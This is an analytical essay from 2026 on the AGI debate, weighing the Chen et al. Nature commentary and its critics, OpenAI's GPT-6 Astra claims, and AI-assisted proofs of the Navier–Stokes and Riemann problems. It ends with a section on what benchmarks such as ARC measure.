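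Bubeck said only that reaching AGI was plausible. Bender objected to the assumption that it exists somewhere in the future. When the moderator raised the ARC puzzles, Bender answered that every benchmark is a selection, with a “whole wide world” outside it, and that people sit licensing exams instead of benchmarks. Bubeck agreed to some extent. He ended by saying that language models are both parrot and spark and that the balance is shifting. Although he was the lead author of “Sparks”, he did not say that AGI had arrived.

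### A commentary in *Nature*

Four academics made a fuller case in *Nature* in February 2026, under the title “Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear” (as given by ZDNet Korea). They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on philosophy, data science and policy. They developed their case over a year of discussion at the University of California San Diego.

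They start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They then define general intelligence as having enough breadth and depth of cognitive abilities. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in those domains. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their admission that “any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary”. They instead settle what counts as “enough” by clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

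Next they set aside four things that they think people wrongly demand of a machine.

- **Perfection.** Physicists do not have to match Einstein to count as intelligent.
- **Universality.** No individual can do every cognitive task. An octopus can control eight arms independently, and people are no less general for being unable to.
- **Likeness to people.** The human brain is one design for intelligence, and there may be others.
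- **Superintelligence.** A standard that no human meets cannot be the standard for human-level intelligence.

Chen sums up the approach in Johnson's account for the University of California, saying that insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too. By this standard, a model does not have to equal both the best chemist and the best translator, because no single person does.

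Since no one test is decisive, the four sort the evidence into three levels.

| Level | Examples | Current models, according to Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | School exams, adequate conversation, simple reasoning | Reached |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problems in several fields, complex code, dozens of languages | Reached |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary discoveries, consistently beating top experts in many fields | Not required, since people do not reach it |

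The lowest level is named after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine could pass as a person in a typed conversation. In March 2025, another group at the same university reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers had instructed it to adopt a humanlike persona. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program, then said which was the person.

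Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and the real people it was up against only 27% of the time. If judges had been unable to tell the two apart, they would have picked each about half the time, so they must have noticed some difference and mistaken a sign of the machine for a sign of humanity. The result shows that GPT-4.5 could produce a convincing conversational manner, but it is little evidence of breadth or depth. Discounting it would weaken Chen and colleagues' argument only slightly, because the argument depends mainly on their expert level.

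The step from their first definition to their second is a more serious weakness, because a system can have wide and deep abilities and still be unable to do “almost all” of what people do. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects to a related slip, from “general intelligence” to “AGI”. The philosophical question may be whether a machine has the broad kind of ability that people have, but many readers take “AGI” to mean a machine that could replace them at work. A reader can accept that a machine has this broad ability and still doubt that it is ready for the job.

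This ambiguity may also explain why, in a March 2025 survey that the commentary discusses, 76% of the AI researchers who answered thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to vague definitions, fear of displacement and commercial interests. But the respondents may have been using a higher standard for AGI, in which case they and Chen's group could both be right about the machines.

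### Their answers to objections

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections. They argue against the charge that models only parrot their training data, saying that models solve new, unpublished mathematics problems and that training on code improves their reasoning in other subjects. They also complain that each time a model succeeds at one step, critics predict it will fail at the next. This is a fair complaint about Bender and Koller's prediction, but it does not address Bender's claim about communicative intent.

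Chen and colleagues say a system has a world model if it can answer questions about what would happen if circumstances were different, which is a modest requirement. Asked about dropping a glass and a pillow onto a tiled floor, a current model correctly predicts that only the glass will break. But one correct answer about a familiar accident is weak evidence of a world model. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on shortest taxi routes did very well until it met detours, which are the kind of changed circumstance that Chen and colleagues' definition covers. The definition is usable, but testing whether a system meets it takes a long and awkward series of questions.

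They consider the demand for a body a prejudice that people apply only to AI. Most people would consider an alien intelligent if it talked to them by radio, and Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Several readers of Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, were unconvinced. Will Conner noted that Hawking had a body. He added that people who stress embodiment usually care about adapting to feedback from one's surroundings, which many animals do without a human shape. Daniel Story found it strange to call the demand human-centered when the commentary itself defines AGI by the tasks humans can do. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, the radio alien is intelligent but does not meet that definition.

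Chen and colleagues concede that models do not form independent goals and that even coding agents usually act only when a user starts them. They argue that intelligence does not require this independence, because an oracle like the one at Delphi would be intelligent if it answered questions accurately, even if it never acted on its own initiative. They say autonomy matters for moral responsibility. Conner thinks they dismiss autonomy too quickly, because some experts hold that general intelligence includes forming new goals when a situation changes and pursuing them flexibly. The oracle example persuades only people who do not already hold that view.

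Two of their answers compare the models' failings with human ones. Models state falsehoods, but people have false memories and cognitive biases, and often state the resulting errors confidently. One commenter replied that a philosophy professor could say roughly where their own answers were likely to be weak, and doubted that a chatbot could. Researchers can test this by asking both how confident they are in their answers and comparing that with the errors they make.

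The other comparison concerns learning. Models need vastly more examples than children do, but Chen and colleagues argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of playing chess, but it is less helpful if the task is to pick up a new job in a few weeks, where slow learning is itself the failure. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would still reason better. Most people would fail that standard too, so it is closer to an ideal of intelligence than to a human level.

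### Does it matter how a system gets its answers?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing on Daily Nous, rejects the whole method of judging intelligence by results. A large enough table could list a sensible reply to every possible typed message, and a machine that looked up its replies there would behave perfectly but have no intelligence. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build it, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible strings of 100 words and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. But he says the table's size doesn't matter, because the example shows that something can behave intelligently without being intelligent.

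The table example does show that good behavior cannot guarantee intelligence, but good behavior can still be evidence of it. A table of every question would be impossibly large, so a real chatbot must answer new questions well in some other way. Researchers can investigate how, as Li and colleagues did when they found a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, make a similar objection with more evidence. They say Chen and colleagues mistake an increasingly good statistical approximation of intelligence for intelligence itself. They give the example of pigeons that psychologists trained in the 1960s to pick out photographs containing people. The birds could sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

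They also describe an experiment by Loru and colleagues (2025) in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups often agreed. But when evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings even when the uncertainty was explicit in the text. In medical studies, models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, which suggests that they had not been using those inputs. They also became unstable after minor changes to the material.

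These findings are more useful than the general contrast between approximation and intelligence because they identify situations in which systems that work differently from people will also behave differently, and anyone can repeat the tests on newer models. If later models learned to withhold judgment when they had too little evidence, Quattrociocchi and colleagues could still say that the underlying process was wrong, but they could no longer use these findings to show that the process matters.

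Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. These figures depend on how fast companies reorganize as well as on what the software can do, so even very capable software could add little to a firm that has not decided how to use it.

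Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse the other side of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that high scores on fixed tests later replaced this standard. They are right that the pioneers stressed novelty and learning. But neither Legg and Hutter nor Goertzel, whom they cite for the original standard, set a pass mark that current systems could fail. The early definitions treated AGI more as a matter of degree than as a threshold, so it is hard to show that anyone has moved the threshold.

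### Judging an imitation by how well it imitates

Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of AI, rejects the argument from behavior in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026). Researchers once used functionalism, roughly the view that a mind is whatever does what a mind does, to decide which signs of thought to look for. Salvaggio argues that the industry now designs language models to show those signs by producing text that looks thoughtful. In Salvaggio's view, this makes it circular to treat such text as evidence of thought, a problem that did not exist in Turing's time.

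In Maudlin's analogy, a grocery shopper can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If the shopper learns that many people have been making imitation fruit, a glance is no longer enough, even though the apples look the same. But the shopper can still bite one. A maker who wanted an imitation to pass that test, and every other test a cook might try, would eventually have to make something edible.

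Salvaggio's objection therefore counts heavily against the Turing-test result as evidence for AGI, because the model was told to seem human and the judges scored how human it seemed. It counts much less against a program that runs or a solution to an olympiad problem, which has to be correct whether or not it looks thoughtful. Salvaggio accepts this for software, writing that a machine which behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

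He worries more about work in which language has to convey something a person has lived through. A model can write about police brutality without ever having been hit, and write consoling words for a lonely person without being there. He argues that calling the system generally intelligent encourages people to give it such work because it did well at other things. The warning about the label is sensible, although a person who had never been hit could also write a good study of police violence by interviewing people who had.

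### The declarations about GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). In the spring, he had put himself at "70 to 80% there" (R&D World, *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*). In OpenAI's demonstrations, Astra formatted a legal contract and booked a tennis court while doing other jobs.

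Reporters asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration. He answered that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a “mission concept or spiritual concept” (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The launch materials made no formal claim of AGI (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). Days earlier, Sam Altman had called the term very poorly defined and at best “an irrelevant marketing term” (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Counting Mark Chen's estimate of 80%, three senior people at OpenAI gave three different answers within about a week.

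Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote “AGI has arrived” on X in September 2026. Earlier that year, he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. He defined it modestly, as an agent that could create a billion-dollar app that went viral and then faded, and said that 100,000 such agents had zero chance of building Nvidia. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* notes that the September post also promoted Nvidia's chips and called for 400,000 more of them, and that Huang had recently said AGI doesn't matter. The post is weak evidence that AGI has arrived, because Huang had so much to gain from saying so.

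Huang's claim also had support from outside the chip business. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in the spring that the physicist who invented the term "AGI", evidently Mark Gubrud, had recently said AGI was here.

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a long-standing conference and journal on the subject, published a response, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted. It therefore assesses Astra against many of the tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. In one of these, Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a machine must walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In Nils Nilsson's employment test, machines must do the jobs that people are paid to do. The Lovelace test requires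 a creation that the system's designers cannot explain from its design. The paper also includes the ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed as a test of generality.

The comparison includes Turing and Lovelace test results only from earlier GPT models. Astra scored well on recent benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, but the organization behind those puzzles cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A stronger internal model produced the solution, and Astra only put the proof into checkable form. This distinction matters because "general" has to describe one system, not a company's whole range of products.

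### Which disagreements are about facts?

One way to sort these disputes is to ask what the two sides would still disagree about if they had seen the result of every test they could think of. Those disagreements are about the standard for AGI.

| Subject | What tests could settle | What depends on the standard |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | How often a system errs, and whether its confidence drops when it does | How much error a general intelligence may make |
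| World models | Whether its answers stay consistent when the situation changes | Whether consistent answers are enough |
| Bodies | Whether it can run a robot in a strange kitchen | Whether making coffee is a cognitive task |
| Autonomy | How long it can pursue a goal without help | Whether it must choose the goal |
| Learning | How much practice it needs for a new job | Whether slow learners count |
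| Mechanism | Whether its methods fail where a person's would not | Whether a flawless system could still be a mere approximation |

Tests can show whether GPT-5's successors are any better at storing new long-term memories, but whether a weakness there disqualifies a system depends on how AGI is defined. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, compared language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, who may be unable to recall earlier conversations. Duffy does not think such people lack general intelligence. But a person with severe amnesia would struggle in most jobs, and OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at jobs. The same weakness therefore nearly disqualifies a system under the charter's definition, though it is acceptable under Chen and colleagues'.

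Goertzel's verdict on Astra similarly depends on the standard for AGI. After using the model, he told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. He meant this as a reason not to call it AGI. Chen and colleagues do not require AGI to outperform an expert, so they would not count his first point as an objection.

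## Do new mathematical proofs refute the "stochastic parrot" view?

Goertzel's remark that Astra lacked a creative spark resembles an older complaint, that language models only recombine what people have already written. The best evidence against it comes from mathematics. Between September and November 2026, AI systems proved several results that mathematicians had sought for decades, and they could not have copied these proofs because nobody had written them. How much this weakens Bender's case depends on which claim "stochastic parrot" refers to, since people use the phrase for at least three.

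### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how water, air and other fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. The alternative is blowup, in which the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time, even though friction tends to even out the motion.

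On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that a fluid starting at rest can blow up under a smooth outside force. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up while its total energy stays finite. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, running on an internal model much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, roughly the length of a million novels.

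OpenAI's staff steered the search, though they did not supply the argument. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a breakdown. After about 100 agents settled a version of the problem for the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction, staff moved agents over from other prize problems and gave them that solution to work from. Staff also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to combine the best ideas from different groups.

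GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match OpenAI's written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is still proved, but the paper gives readers a different argument from the one the software checked.

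On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a stronger result (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). They proved that blowup can happen with f = 0, when no outside force acts on the fluid. Zero counts as a smooth force, so this also answers the prize question, and the blowup can't be attributed to a cleverly chosen force. They relied heavily on AI, and their proof has a computer-checkable version. The mathematician Terence Tao discusses the proof in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity..." (November 2026).

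### Waves and needles

In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. Waves that start out spread over a region can pile up at one instant, as ripples from the rim of a cup do when they meet in the middle. The conjecture concerns how much milder this focusing is when averaged over a period of time.

It also implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about shapes that contain, for every direction, a needle pointing that way. Such a shape can have zero volume, but the conjecture holds that it still has the full dimension of the space around it. People had proved this only up to three dimensions, and the three-dimensional case only in 2025. The new proof covers every dimension. According to OpenAI's "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (October 2026), its models found the proof on October 18 and formalized it in Lean the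 next day.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers where the sum itself does not converge. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all those other points have a real part of exactly 1/2.

Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. For example, a standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, and the true count is 78,498. If the hypothesis holds, the formula's error in counting the primes below x is less than √x · ln(x) / (8π) for any x above 2,657. At a million, that limit is about 550. Without the hypothesis, mathematicians could not rule out much larger errors for larger numbers.

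AI systems approached a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in stages. In August an unreleased Claude model raised the share of zeros proven to lie where the hypothesis predicts from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic, after an employee asked it to try the whole problem. On October 6 OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with an internal version of Claude. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating calls the October result a “colossal shock” and the November one several orders of magnitude more shocking.

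Alpöge contributed much more to this proof than OpenAI's staff did to theirs. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains. Stepanov had used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, and Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Near the end, Alpöge wrote, Claude “far outpaced me”, and he has not yet mastered some of the mathematics it used. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skillful jockey on a very fast horse, in a New York Times report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

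The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to check by reading. Lean can confirm that the proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, explains that volunteers therefore compared Alpöge's theorem with the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Two separate tools confirmed that the two statements were identical.

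Someone could also fake a proof by assuming what it is meant to prove. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that this one assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used Claude to run the checks, but the checkers are ordinary programs, several of them by independent programmers, so the results don't depend on Claude's judgment. Dozens of people also compiled the proof and got the same result. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day.

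### Could a public chatbot have done this?

The September Navier–Stokes proof and the Riemann proof came from models that the public could not use. The Navier–Stokes proof also took 10,000 copies of the model working together for four days, at a cost that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put at several million dollars. These results show what the method can achieve, but they are only indirect evidence about the chatbots that people use.

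Some evidence also comes from released models. Buckmaster and Alpöge's earlier work on fluids used several AI models, including OpenAI products that Buckmaster paid for as an ordinary customer. *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, a humorous blog post by The Random Archivist, describes a sixteen-year-old who works on open conjectures with GPT-6.2 Astra, a released model. By November 26 her catalog had 168 entries, including partial solutions, and Lean had verified the stated results of 87. These counts don't measure how hard or important the problems were, but people can evidently now find new results with released models.

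### Who deserves the credit for Navier–Stokes?

Before September, Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working privately on closely related equations. By August 22 they had a Lean-checked proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth external force. They announced it late on September 7, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, and said they had hurried because the company had heard about their progress.

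OpenAI agrees that a rumor about the pair prompted its effort. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data. It says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. According to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026), OpenAI says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. OpenAI recognizes that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with a force.

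Buckmaster says he does not know whether OpenAI used his data and is not accusing anyone. He was suspicious because hardly anyone else was using a smooth force to attack the problem. OpenAI responds that it gave its agents every official version of the problem, including the ones that allow a force. Buckmaster also alleged that Bubeck pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge works at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations “false and inflammatory”.

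Both teams' strategy came from two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they build a flow from infinitely many layers, each well behaved on its own. Together the layers blow up, but the combined outside force had always been rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The AI systems found ways to make it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two Spanish researchers the heroes of the story.

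Buckmaster and Alpöge had a proof for the Euler equations and an unchecked one for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. Even if OpenAI's model had somehow learned from Buckmaster's drafts, it would still have taken a step that nobody had written down, though a shorter one than OpenAI suggested in its announcement. The possibility matters more to working mathematicians, who have to decide whether to type unpublished ideas into a company's product, than to the "stochastic parrot" debate.

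### Why mathematics suits these systems

A program can check a mathematical proof, so developers can train a model on its own successful proofs, as they do with sums and software. Each round of training can help the model solve harder problems, and because people don't have to write the solutions, the examples aren't limited to what people already know. Checking only the final answer can reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number, but Lean, a proof-checking program, rejects a proof if any step is wrong.

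Checking also greatly reduces the number of attempts a search needs. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and a model gets each one right one time in ten. If the model guessed the whole proof at once, it would succeed about once in 10^100 attempts. If a checker could confirm each right step before the model went on, the model would need about ten tries per step, or 1,000 in all.

That example overstates how much the checker contributes. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it helps prove the theorem. Because infinitely many valid steps don't help, the model has to find the useful ones.

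Systems that combine a model with a checker had been improving before September. In 2025 mathematicians tried one called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). One of the mathematicians thought an expert might have got any single result in a few months. In May 2026 George Tsoukalas and colleagues described an agent in which a language model proposes proof strategies and Lean checks each step. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) reports that it solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

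People can't check most work this way. No program can confirm that a letter of condolence is kind or that a business plan is wise, and models are weaker at such open-ended tasks.

### Gebru and Bender's reply

Two weeks after OpenAI's September announcement, Gebru and Bender argued that the companies' mathematical results were less novel than announced and used other people's work. They also said the companies chose fields in which answers can be verified and tuned their systems on those fields. Some mathematicians had already accused OpenAI of breaking the norms of research over ten results it released in August, as Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Gebru has also said that OpenAI uses advanced mathematics to impress ordinary people, according to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*.

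They were right that the September proof drew on others' work, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa deserved more prominence than they got. But their complaint is about credit. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on a theorem by Ken Ribet, and nobody thinks Wiles was parroting Ribet.

The charge that the results are less novel than announced was reasonable in September, when the agents had completed a strategy that people had devised, but it fits the later proofs badly. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, and Keating is an expert who is unlikely to be swayed by a press release. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released his own draft proof on the same day as Alpöge, after almost 12 years of work. But his approach is completely different, and he had kept it away from AI systems partly because he feared they would use his ideas without credit.

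It is harder to judge how new the ideas in the Riemann proof are, because nobody fully understands it yet, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The quasi-Riemann proof is better evidence of whether AI can produce new ideas, because human experts have worked through it. One of them called the implications “staggering” in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

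Gebru and Bender's point about the choice of field still holds. All of these results are in mathematics that software can check, and success there may not carry over to a task like planning a wedding, an example from Understanding AI. The companies also publicize their successes more than their failures. In September OpenAI had its agents try all the open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one. In October it released about 700 results after trying 4,000 open problems, according to the critical blog post *Slopocalypse*, which also says some of the proofs were wrong. These are good reasons not to infer general ability from the proofs, but the correct ones are still impressive as mathematics.

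### Can a parrot say something new and true?

Many people take "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that can only repeat its training text. The 2026 proofs refute the claim that chatbots are parrots in this sense. They prove particular statements that mathematicians had been trying to settle for decades. A sceptic could answer that novelty is easy to achieve, since a program that strings symbols together at random will eventually produce a new true statement, but such a program would not produce proofs of those particular statements.

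Bender and her co-authors never explicitly made this claim. Their argument was about meaning, and a system that joins likely sequences will often produce new combinations. The proofs therefore weaken the popular version of the parrot argument more than the published one.

### Can it reason reliably?

Another version of the claim is that language models cannot reason, or cannot do so reliably. The proofs refute the claim that they cannot reason, because finding a useful path among endless valid steps is most of what people mean by mathematical reasoning, even if Bender and Inie would call it something else.

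A system can be reliable even when its parts are not. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly include a correct one, and a checker will find it. Without the checker, the same model would give its user a wrong answer 999 times in 1,000.

The Navier–Stokes agents offer some evidence that models can reason correctly through a long argument on their own. They reached their solution before Astra formalized it in Lean, which suggests that their reasoning was largely sound before the final check. Hansen's finding weakens this evidence, since Astra may have formalized a different proof from the one in the paper. The wrong proofs in OpenAI's October release show that its internal model could not always tell a correct argument from an incorrect one. So the proofs establish that a model with a checker can reason reliably in mathematics, but they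 don't show how far to trust a chatbot's unchecked reasoning.

### Does it mean anything by it?

None of this refutes Bender's main claim, that there is no communicative intent behind the text. A proof can be correct whether or not anything meant to communicate it, just as a calculator's answer can. People chose the problems and had checked that Mathlib's statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Lean handles only form, in Bender and Koller's sense, and human experts connected the symbols to what mathematicians mean by them.

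Mathematicians usually expect a proof to show why a theorem is true as well as that it is true. Nobody has yet learned why from the Riemann proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it “frankly completely outrageous” that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Alpöge says he intends to write it up properly. Bender could argue that the proof is unreadable because these systems lack what she says they lack, the aim of getting an idea across to someone else. But the unreadable proof is weak evidence for that, because human mathematicians who very much want to be understood write unreadable papers too.

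## What do benchmark scores measure?

Most claims about AGI rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems. Companies publish a table of scores with nearly every new model, and many readers take higher scores as progress toward general intelligence. But a score only counts right answers to particular questions, so inferring general ability from it requires a further argument. Bender and her co-authors doubt that anyone has a good one. François Chollet has spent years trying to supply one with his ARC puzzles.

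### The museum with a door to everything else

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues criticize treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones toward flexible, general AI. The title comes from a Sesame Street storybook in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world (TechTalks, *Why we must rethink AI benchmarks*, 2021). After many rooms, he wonders where they put everything else and finds a door labeled “Everything Else”, which leads outside.

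Their technical complaint is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A spelling test, for example, is a valid test of spelling but not of writing. ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs, became the standard test of machine vision in the 2010s. About 120 of the 1,000 categories in its main competition were dog breeds, and the list was not based on an analysis of what seeing involves. A high score showed that a system could sort photographs of that kind, which is useful but much less than "visual understanding".

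Adding more tasks to a benchmark still leaves others out. Pollsters can learn about a whole country from 1,000 voters because they can draw a random sample from a list of voters. There is no list of all the tasks an intelligent system might face, so an average over whichever tasks were available has no known relation to general ability. Raji and colleagues leave open whether AGI is possible. They want benchmarks to go back to testing defined tasks, alongside other methods such as audits and the study of errors.

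Their argument is a sound objection to treating a score as proof of general ability, but a finite test can still support a broad conclusion. A driving test covers only a few miles of road, yet examiners rely on it because they have checked that most people who pass go on to drive adequately on other roads. Machines may pass a test for different reasons than people do, so researchers have to check separately whether a machine's score predicts how it performs outside the test.

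### Measuring how fast a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at one task is weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and would probably learn other things well too. But a chess program may owe its skill entirely to the people who wrote it. Chollet argues that with enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like, and that this skill doesn't show how the system would cope with a different task.

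Up to this point he and Bender's group largely agree. But Chollet concludes that researchers should measure learning instead of skill. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows, and what it experiences, into skill at tasks it has not met before. Leaving out some averaging, each task contributes

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

where priors are the knowledge the system starts with, and the difficulty is greater the less its practice resembles the test. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new game with a difficulty of 100. Both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 10 units of practice and the other needs 190. The first scores 100/20, or 5, and the second scores 100/200, or 0.5.

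A reply written as a dialogue, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), doubts that this efficiency is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence. In practice, nobody can measure most of the terms in the formula exactly, so Chollet designed a test meant to hold them constant. Every task is new and depends only on simple knowledge that people seem to have from early childhood, such as the fact that objects persist and can collide.

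### One ARC puzzle

In one of Chollet's examples, a red shape moves toward a blue shape until they touch. Here is a simplified one-row version, with R for red, B for blue and a dot for an empty cell.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First example | R · · · B | · · · R B |
| Second example | B · · R · | B R · · · |
| Test | R · B · · | ? |

The first example suggests the rule “move red three cells to the right”, but in the second, red moves two cells to the left. “Move red toward blue until they touch” fits both examples and gives · R B · · as the answer to the test. To find that rule, a solver has to see the letters as objects, notice that only one moves, and recognize that it stops because it touches the other.

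The real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colors, usually with about three examples. The solver has to work out the size of the answer grid and the color of every cell. The original version allowed three attempts. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't solve the next.

People find most ARC-AGI puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 3% on it, compared with 60% for the average person (*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*). By that November, the best competition entry had reached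 24%.

Over time, the puzzles became less novel to the models. Chollet had chosen puzzles that he thought would be hard to generate artificially, but the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run the tests, describes how a company could do it. A model invents puzzles in the same style, solves them, has a program check the answers and trains on the successful solutions, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colors. In its working, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors that ARC uses for those numbers. By Chollet's own standard, some of these later scores reflect training on similar puzzles rather than an ability to solve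 new ones.

### Games without instructions

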